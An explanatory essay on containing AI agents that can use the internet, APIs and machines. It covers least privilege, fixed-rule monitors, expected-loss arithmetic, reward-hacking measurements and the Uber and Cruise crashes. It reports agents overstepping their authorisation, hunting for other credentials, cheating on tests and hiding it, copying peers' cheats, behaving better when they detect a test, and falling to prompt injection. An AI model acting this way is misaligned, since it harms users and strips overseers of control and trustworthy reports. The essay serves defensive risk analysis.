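# Containing AI systems that can use the internet, software interfaces and machines

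## What containment is and what kinds of access it limits

In AI safety, containment means limits on what an AI system can reach and change that hold whether or not the system behaves well. These limits may cut the system off from the internet, restrict which files and accounts it can use, cap how much money it can move, or keep a motor it controls below a certain speed. They matter because AI models make mistakes, and the harm from a mistake depends heavily on the model's access.

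Suppose a company asks a language model to help delete old backups. The model gets one folder name wrong, so the command it writes would delete the customer database. If the model can only produce text, a person has to run the command and may notice the mistake first. If the model can run commands on the company's live server, the database is deleted within moments, and any orders placed since the last good backup are lost. In a warehouse, one wrong coordinate in a command to a robot arm could send the arm to where someone is standing.

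The mistake is about the same size each time, but how much it could affect depends on the access the system has. Engineers call this range of possible effects the blast radius.

### Agents, tool calls and machines

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, for example by running a command itself, rather than only writing answers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's agent Codex, similarly distinguishes chatbot users, who ask questions and get responses, from agent users, who hand over whole tasks that the system carries out by inspecting files, running commands and using other tools. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, adds that agents can work with little continuing human oversight and sometimes create subagents for parts of a job.

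The model only produces output such as text. Some of that output is a tool call, a request for software to carry out one action, such as running a command, fetching a page or moving a robot arm. An ordinary program around the model reads the call, executes it and returns the result, and the model then writes its next call. Because this program executes the calls, engineers can add a step that checks or blocks a call before it runs.

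Many tool calls go to an API, an interface through which one program sends commands to another, such as one run by a cloud provider or payment service. Commands that affect the physical world end at an actuator, a device that turns a command into physical movement or change, such as a motor, valve or heater.

### Reading, writing, spending and moving

Fetching a page from the internet normally changes nothing on it, so the main danger of read access is what the page can make the agent do. In prompt injection, text placed in a page, file or message makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework that sorts the risks of agents by what the agents can do, lists prompt injection under internet and search access and describes malicious websites that carry instructions for any agent that reads them. An agent that can only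 read public pages will at worst give a bad answer as a result, but one that also has access to a mailbox may forward the mail. Reading can also send information out, because every request for a page contains a web address, and an agent can put private data into that address.

Writing to the internet includes posting a comment, submitting a form, uploading a file or sending a message. It affects people who never agreed to deal with an AI system, and it is often hard to undo. An action is reversible if people can fully undo its effects with a known amount of time and resources. Saving an email draft is usually reversible, but sending the email is not, because the recipient may already have read it.

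An API often requires a credential, such as a password, key or token, that lets its holder use a system. An agent that holds one acts with the authority of the account behind it, and a bank that receives a valid transfer order has little reason to ask whether a person or a model wrote it. The harm a mistake can do therefore depends on the credential's permissions, which may be far broader than the task requires. "API access" can mean a key that only reads one calendar or one that administers a whole cloud account, so a reader judging a product needs to know what the agent's key permits.

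Physical access differs again because an injured person cannot be restored from a backup. The University of California, Berkeley's voluntary guidance, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), counts the ability to cause physical harm directly, for instance by controlling a robot's motors, among the factors that could make the harm from a model severe or catastrophic. It tells developers to weigh the magnitude of a possible impact as well as its likelihood, particularly where the effects are irreversible.

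In practice these kinds of access overlap. An API key for a building's heating system counts as physical access, even if it is labelled as something else on the product's settings page. It is safer to classify a permission by what could change as a result of using it than by the name of the tool.

### How containment differs from training and filtering

The company in the example can protect its database in several ways. The model's developer can train the model to check folder names before it deletes anything. The company can add a filter, which is software that inspects what goes into the model or comes out of it and blocks whatever looks harmful. Or it can give the agent a credential that doesn't allow it to delete databases. Only this last measure is containment. Training makes the bad command rarer and a filter catches some of the rest, but any command that still gets through will delete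 the database. With the restricted credential, the server will refuse the command no matter how often the agent sends it.

Researchers also separate these categories, though not always cleanly. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, lists model hardening, guardrails on inputs and outputs, and access control under separate headings. But it puts an allowlist of web addresses under input guardrails. An allowlist permits only the addresses, commands or actions on it, so it is containment by the definition used here.

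An action classifier, a model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it before it runs, is a harder case. It sits outside the agent, as a barrier should, but it makes errors. Its false-negative rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through, can't safely be assumed to be zero, and an agent or an outsider may find wording that gets past it.

Fixed rules are easier to reason about. *RATION* (2026), a proposed access-control system for agents, uses rules such as "send only to this address", "at most $200 per transfer" and "at most three emails". A monitor with fixed logic checks every tool call against the rules and keeps a running count, because a cap on single transfers would not stop an agent from making fifty of them. RATION builds its rules from records of past tasks and from the user's request, so a rule can still be wrong for the task. But if hidden text on a web page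 led the agent to attempt a $5,000 transfer, a monitor enforcing the $200 limit would still block it.

All this assumes that the agent cannot rewrite the rules. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) argues that a newer Berkeley profile, written specifically for agents, fails on this point. The profile lists dangers such as agents that subvert oversight or copy themselves, but according to the Stanford critique, the controls it proposes work only if those dangers have not occurred. That may not be fair to the whole document, but it is reasonable to test a control by whether it would still work if they had. An off switch that the agent has permission to edit depends on the agent's good behaviour, so it does not meet the definition of containment.

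### From laboratory isolation to connected products

Early research on containment dealt with far more isolated machines. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked how to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most mental tasks, before anyone understands its abilities or motives. Their example is a system that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and has no aim except a high score. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to the largest number its memory can hold, about 2.1 billion. If the test software can register larger numbers than the game can, the system has a reason to continue. Even without a malicious goal, it might find a flaw in the software around the game, run code on the host computer and from there discover the internet.

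Babcock and colleagues concluded that a container should block every unintended channel in or out, starting with the internet. It should also protect the logs from tampering, include shutdown checks that the system cannot remove, and let testers restore the hardware to a clean state after a test. They also noted that testing is the main way to learn whether a system is dangerous, but that testing a capable enough system may itself be dangerous.

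A year later, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) narrowed their focus mainly to laboratory tests, where people can physically disconnect the machine. They saw containment as a temporary way to work safely on better solutions, such as systems that learn what people value or systems that help their makers correct them (a property known as corrigibility).

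Both papers also graded containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment includes firewalls and sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to keep whatever runs inside them from affecting anything outside. Heavy containment might mean letting the system answer only a few yes-or-no questions. The 2017 paper predicted that developers in a competitive race would reject heavy measures because anyone who adopted them would fall behind.

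AI companies made access to the outside world part of what they sell. Barrett and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that developers routinely gave models access to the web. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the larger shift to the start of 2026, when ordinary people began to let agents such as Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenClaw read and write their files, control their browsers and run scripts on their computers. Containment has since returned as a selling point. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Fortune (2026) that proper sandboxing would allow coding agents to reach billions of users.

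OpenAI said at the end of September 2026 that Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for general office tasks, had more than 35 million weekly users, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The figure was 10 million in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). ChatGPT as a whole had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in September.

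Companies report being further along. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year before. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. In a survey by the services company Genpact, 79% of respondents had agents in live use, but only 20% said their organisations used them broadly and consistently (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*). Most of these firms have therefore connected agents to some of their systems, but far fewer to all of them. Supervision may also be thinning, since Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point in a week.

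### Lax by choice, by oversight or by failure

When an agent reaches something it should not have, there was often no barrier in its way, even though people tend to say that it escaped. It helps to find out which of three things happened, because their remedies are very different.

Containment is sometimes lax because someone has deliberately granted access, for realism or convenience. Realism is a common motive in cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. These tests normally use simulated targets, but a simulation without a working internet connection may not resemble the conditions a real attacker would face. In business, the usual motive is convenience. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In it, 56% of respondents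 said their organisations let agents make certain changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to allow this within a year. The July figure was 75%. The drop may partly reflect differences in who answered, but both figures are majorities. Forgoing human review can be reasonable if the changes are small and easy to undo.

Containment can also be lax through oversight, without anyone deciding to loosen it. A setting keeps its default value, or an engineer opens a connection to fix a fault and forgets to close it. Babcock and colleagues expected this even of machines with no network link, since developers may create unintended connections to get round technical problems. It is hard to say how many teams check for such gaps. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) looked at how 35 developers of agent products deal with risk. Eight limited which tools their agents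 could use and how, and nine controlled access to data and tools. These groups may overlap, so at least 18 of the 35 reported neither measure. Some of those may have had limits they did not think to mention, so this is only a rough indication.

In a failure, a barrier was set up as intended but did not hold. For the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They recommended layering several dissimilar barriers so that one flaw would not open the whole system. Layering protects well against failure, but it does nothing about an administrator's key that somebody deliberately gave the agent, or about outbound traffic (data sent from inside a sandbox to other networks, also called egress) that nobody remembered to block.

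### What risk catalogues and agencies advise

Published advice on web access is fairly consistent and fairly loose. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for people who write technical standards. It lists two ways to restrict a system's web access during training. Developers can make the access read-only by disabling web forms and POST requests, which submit data to a site, or they can confine the system to a local network. These measures are meant to keep the system from overloading other people's web services with requests, or from posting harmful content before its developers have trained it not to. Read-only access addresses the posting but does much less about the first risk, because a flood of page requests can also overload a site. A local network is the stronger measure there. The catalogue describes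 measures without prescribing them, so a developer who trains a model on the open web has not breached it.

Barrett and colleagues accept that web access has become routine, but they see a case for restricting it, especially for the most capable models, because access combined with a sudden jump in ability could contribute to misuse or loss of control. They recommend sandboxing and limited internet access for agents with hazardous capabilities, but they don't specify how limited that access should be. A developer learns that a capability is hazardous by testing for it, so the limits have to be in place before the test result that would justify them. The same difficulty appeared in the 2016 paper.

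Newer advice addresses the organisations that use agents as well as those that build them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* announces recommendations issued with agencies in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its May 2026 summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally, limit them to low-risk tasks and enforce strict privilege controls. The agencies write that, until standards mature, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive).

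Strict privilege control follows an old rule of computer security called least privilege, which gives a user or program only the permissions its current task needs. The company with the backups would give its agent a credential that can delete files only in the backup folder. The agent would still get the folder name wrong, but the server would return an error message instead of deleting the files.

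## How access multiplies the cost of a mistake

The loss from a mistake depends on what the agent can access, whether anyone can undo the action, how fast the agent works, how many actions it takes, and how many copies of it share the same fault.

An AI system's reach, or blast radius, limits how much damage one mistake can do, and how much of that damage lasts depends on whether the action can be reversed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a business whose agents make 100,000 calls a day would still take 800 irreversible actions in that time.

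Speed matters because people cannot stop an error before they notice it. The same study timed turns in Claude Code, each running from a user's request to the agent's next stop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent that makes one call every ten seconds makes 270 calls in 45 minutes, and if the third rests on a misreading, later calls may build on it.

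More actions also mean more chances to err, and people tend to supervise harder tasks less. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, probably in part because approving every step of a long job is impractical.

The last factor has no close parallel among human staff. Copies of a model are identical, so wording that misleads one may mislead all of them, whereas an employee who misunderstands an instruction usually does so alone.

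### Four kinds of error

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts harmful actions by cause and gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. In many of these examples, the agent understood the goal but went beyond what the user had authorised. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, but the agent also found those on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. Another agent hit a login error and, instead of asking for help, began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, and it is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning resembles ordinary problem-solving.

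An agent can also misjudge what a resource is or who shares it, for example by mistaking a live database for a test copy. When a user said "cancel my job", one agent looked through the jobs running on a group of computers and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

Outside text causes a third kind of error, through prompt injection. The rate of these errors depends on the attacker as well as the model, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until a version works.

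Finally, an agent may pursue a wrong goal. Anthropic wrote, around the time of its Claude 4.6 models, that it did not see this in practice. But the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to classify any other way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how a test's scoring program worked.

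A restricted credential works against all four of these causes. Clearer instructions help against overreach, and clear labels on live systems help against misjudgement, but neither does much about an attacker.

User reports suggest that overreach is the most familiar problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a collection of 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, drawn from public posts. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and one report can carry both labels. Nobody has verified the reports, and people mostly post about failures that surprised or angered them.

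### Expected loss per day

A short formula combines most of these factors:

**Expected loss per day = N × q × m × L**

N is the number of actions per day, q is the chance that each is harmful, m is the share of harmful actions that checks miss, and L is the average loss from each missed one. Fast agents and large fleets raise N, while wide reach and irreversible actions raise L.

Suppose a company's agents perform 100,000 actions a day, and one in 100,000 is harmful. The company can expect one harmful action a day. With no checks, m is 1, and if each harmful action costs $50,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a day.

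Suppose the company adds a check that misses 17% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic measured for one action classifier. The expected loss drops to $8,500 a day. Suppose the company also sets up its systems so that staff can undo nearly everything the agents do, which lowers the cost of a typical harmful action to $500 of staff time. The expected loss then drops to $85 a day.

The $8,500 is a daily average. About every six days, one harmful action would get past the check and cost $50,000, and on most other days the company would lose nothing. A manager who looked at one week without a loss could easily conclude that the problem had gone away.

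Because the factors multiply, halving any of them halves the expected loss. The company can only estimate q and m from past behaviour, and if its estimate of q is ten times too low, the true expected loss is ten times higher than it calculated. The company has more control over L. For example, a payment account that holds $500 and has no overdraft cannot lose more than $500, however badly the agent behaves. This control over L is the main argument for spending effort on containment even when a model seems reliable.

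### The chance of at least one failure

For some losses, such as an injury, the average matters less than whether the event happens at all. If each run of a task has a chance q of failing, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)^n. In the invented company, where q is 1 in 100,000 and n is 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63% each day.

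The formula also shows that a persistent attacker can be likely to succeed even when each attempt has only a small chance. The security startup Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make models misbehave. In its November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 0.3% success rate has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 1,000. At 11.4%, the chance is 70% in ten attempts.

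Real attempts are not independent, as the contest figures show. The tracker lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, an average of more than 1,200 each, with a success rate of 2.8%. If luck alone decided the outcome, anyone who made 100 attempts would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Yet only 1,179 people succeeded. Some of the others may have given up early, but skill probably explains much of the gap, so a skilled attacker has much better odds than the average. An earlier contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute had a similar success rate of about 3.4%, with 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts.

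The same mathematics limits what we can conclude from a clean test record. Suppose a model completes n independent runs without a failure. The usual 95% upper bound on q is the value at which the chance of seeing no failures is only 5%, so (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound is about 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be 1%. If each run is one action, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 harmful actions a day at the invented company. The company would need about 300,000 clean runs to support its assumed rate of 1 in 100,000. A single failure in n runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to roughly 4.7/n.

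A clean record also depends on how well failures are detected. UK AISI uses a language model to spot cheating in its tests and treats the counts as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

### How much models differ

Almost no good public measurements of q exist for ordinary work. The closest current evidence is on cheating, or reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is judged instead of doing the work properly. Gray Swan launched a tracker of this behavior in December 2026 with results for 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

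| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

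Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The highest rate in the table is nearly 80 times the lowest. In the invented example, the check cut the loss to about a sixth and reversibility cut it to a hundredth, so the choice of model could matter as much as either.

Small differences between the top-ranked models are less meaningful. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had at least 125 runs, from 25 scenarios repeated five times. If GPT-6.2 Astra had exactly 125, its 0.8% score would represent a single cheating run, and the upper bound on its true cheating rate would be about 3.8%, close to the score of the two Claude models. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

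These percentages are unsuitable as values of q in the formula because they are measured per run, and a run may contain many actions. They also come from scenarios that offer an opportunity to cheat, which most ordinary tasks may not. If one task in 1,000 offered such an opportunity, a model that cheats in 0.8% of these situations would cheat about 8 times in a million tasks, and a model that cheats in 62.8% of them would cheat about 630 times.

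Cheating is also only a partial proxy for harmful error. An agent that fakes a test result may damage nothing beyond that piece of work, while an agent that isn't trying to cheat can delete a live database it mistakes for a copy. Only 6.0% of the user reports collected in Reward Hacking in the Wild were labeled as reward hacking, far fewer than were labeled as overeagerness or destructive actions.

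The overlap is larger than that figure suggests, because Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary the agent should respect, which can also be a harmful error. In one of its scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files for building software. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

Harmless cheating may also be a warning, as Cawley (2026) suggests in the title of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 supports this idea, finding that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But a model that rarely cheats may still be weak elsewhere. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection in Gray Swan's tests, although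 they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. A company whose agent reads strangers' emails should probably give more weight to the injection results.

Collections of incidents cannot fill this gap. They can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counts the actions that went well. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security products, so it has an interest in the subject, but its list can help readers find cases to trace back to the companies involved.

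### Errors that copies share

The expected loss is the same whether failures come one at a time or all at once. Imagine 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a 1% chance of a $50,000 error on a given day. If they err independently, about ten fail each day and the company loses about $500,000 daily. If one shared trigger makes them all fail together, the company loses nothing on 99 days out of 100 and $50 million on the other. The average is still $500,000 a day, but the company may not survive losing $50 million at once. It will also have a long clean record before that day. The 3/n rule will make that record look far more reassuring than it is, because 1,000 copies that share a trigger amount to little more than one test.

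Errors can also spread from one copy of a model to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents could see a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The rate measured on isolated agents would therefore have been a poor predictor of how often the same model cheats in a team.

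The formula is further complicated because a check can block a harmful action but leave behind an example that raises q for every agent that reads it. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the agents' code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so m was close to zero. Nearly every cheat carried the label "rejected", yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after a second.

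### Rare, very large losses

L is an average, so a few disasters can dominate it. Reward Hacking in the Wild rated 40.7% of its reports as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a minor incident costs $100, a significant one $10,000 and a severe one $1 million. Severe incidents would then account for about 95% of all losses.

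A company that estimates L from its own history can easily miss severe incidents. If 3.4% of incidents are severe, a company with 20 incidents on file has an even chance of never having seen a severe one. If it hasn't, its estimate of L would be about a twentieth of the true figure. It is safer to estimate the cost of the worst action the agent's permissions allow.

Such losses can also grow while q stays the same. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models may cause more harm when they cheat, even if they cheat no more often. A company that upgrades to a stronger model with the same error rate should therefore recalculate L before keeping the old permissions.

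### Test rates that do not carry over

The same model can get very different results on different tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test. In Vaid's experiments, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's cheat accepted, so by the 3/n rule its rate of failing to report should be below about 3.6%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on another benchmark, which is still in development. These figures can all be correct because each applies to a different set of tasks.

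Even a very large sample does not help if it comes from the wrong tasks. In Vaid's networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second of two problems. The 3/n rule would put their failure rate below 0.1%, but on the first problem the share of cheaters had risen to 30%.

Small changes in the wording of an instruction can also change what an agent does. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to show its ability at chess, and it secretly used a chess program in all 20 runs. When the instructions asked for its "own reasoning" instead of its "ability", it did so in only 1 of 10 runs. Hoang suggests that the model may have misread an ambiguous rule rather than knowingly broken one. Brendan Long replied that a tester can try many phrasings and keep the one that works, but a user has to know beforehand that the agent will do what they mean. Long's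 point matters more for estimating losses, because an agent that misreads an instruction can do as much damage as one that ignores it.

Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. In a tentative experiment, peralice placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

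*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until someone measures that, a low failure rate in a test that the model can recognise is weak evidence about q in live use.

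## What road trials of self-driving cars teach about testing in public

Developers of self-driving cars had to work out how to test a fallible system among strangers years before developers of AI agents did. On a closed track, a car meets only the situations its testers thought to set up. To learn how it handles everything else, they have to take it onto public roads, where its mistakes can injure people who never agreed to the test.

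In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock called extensive testing on public roads essential. They compared a self-driving car with a curtain air bag. Engineers can list the temperatures and impacts an air bag must withstand and recreate them in a laboratory, but nobody can write such a list for a city street. AI developers face a similar trade-off when they decide whether to connect a test environment to the internet.

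### From simulation to paid service

Developers usually start in simulation, where the driving software controls a virtual car. A crash there harms no one, and engineers can replay the same scene thousands of times, but they can only test scenes that someone has thought of. They then move to a closed track, where they test a real car with dummies standing in for pedestrians. On public roads, a safety driver at first sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. The company later runs driverless trials and finally opens a paid service.

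California's permits follow the same order. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which covers service to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission also has authority over robotaxis. Cities have less authority. San Francisco had asked the commission to impose safety requirements before it let robotaxis expand there, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

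At every stage, the developer also sets an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car may drive itself. Uber's domain for its tests in Tempe, Arizona, covered urban and rural roads, but not highways, at speeds up to 45 mph. It included night driving but excluded heavy rain and snow. Uber enforced only part of this domain in software. The system would not switch on outside routes that Uber had already mapped, so the route limit was containment by the definition used earlier. The weather limit was an instruction, because the operator had to judge the weather.

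### Uber's crash in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's test software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The road was dry and lit, and the car was on a mapped route and within its speed limit, so the crash happened inside the operational design domain. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

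The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The timings below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
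|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that the object would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still, then that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
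| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and withheld braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software couldn't predict her path. Whenever it changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of her movement across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew about this hazard and relied on the human operator to deal with it. It trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

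Uber had also limited how the car could brake. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, roughly 0.7 g, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software did nothing for one second. This gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software would not use it just to make the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

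The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have worked. Even so, Uber had removed a working safeguard without fully replacing it.

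That left the operator, who spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the video, even though Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

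Investigators call this kind of inattention automation complacency. People monitor a machine badly when it rarely fails. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. An employee who has approved several hundred harmless requests from an AI agent is in a similar position, so a company shouldn't count on that employee to catch a harmful one.

When Uber resumed road tests nine months later, it put two operators back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. It also limited the cars to a one-mile loop and a top speed of 25 mph. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators. It also recommended that a group of experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit.

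### Cruise's collision in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her more than 20 feet.

Cruise had programmed its cars to either stay where they were after a collision or, in many cases, pull over to get out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified this impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car but dangerous when somebody is trapped underneath.

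This is relevant to any system that tries to recover from its own errors. After an accident, a system's understanding of the situation is often wrong, because it failed to predict the accident. An agent that has just deleted the wrong folder may do more damage if it immediately tries to repair the mistake. Stopping and calling a person is often the better default, although stopping can be harmful, for instance halfway through moving a customer's records between two systems.

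Cruise made matters worse by not mentioning the dragging when its employees described the accident the next morning to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise's written reports that afternoon and ten days after the accident also omitted the dragging. These details come from the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, which announced a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise also agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA, which had discovered the omission by watching the video itself.

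The California DMV made a similar complaint, claiming that it learned of the dragging only from another government agency, according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on an outside law firm's investigation. Regulators and companies that buy AI agents should therefore get the original logs as well as the developer's summary.

On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect moved it back to an earlier stage. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country. It had left the business by January 2025, when NHTSA closed its investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025)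 records five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries.

### How many miles are enough

Road testing is a slow way to find very rare faults. Cruise estimated that its software fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, Cruise would have needed to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision just to show that the rate was below one in 10 million miles.

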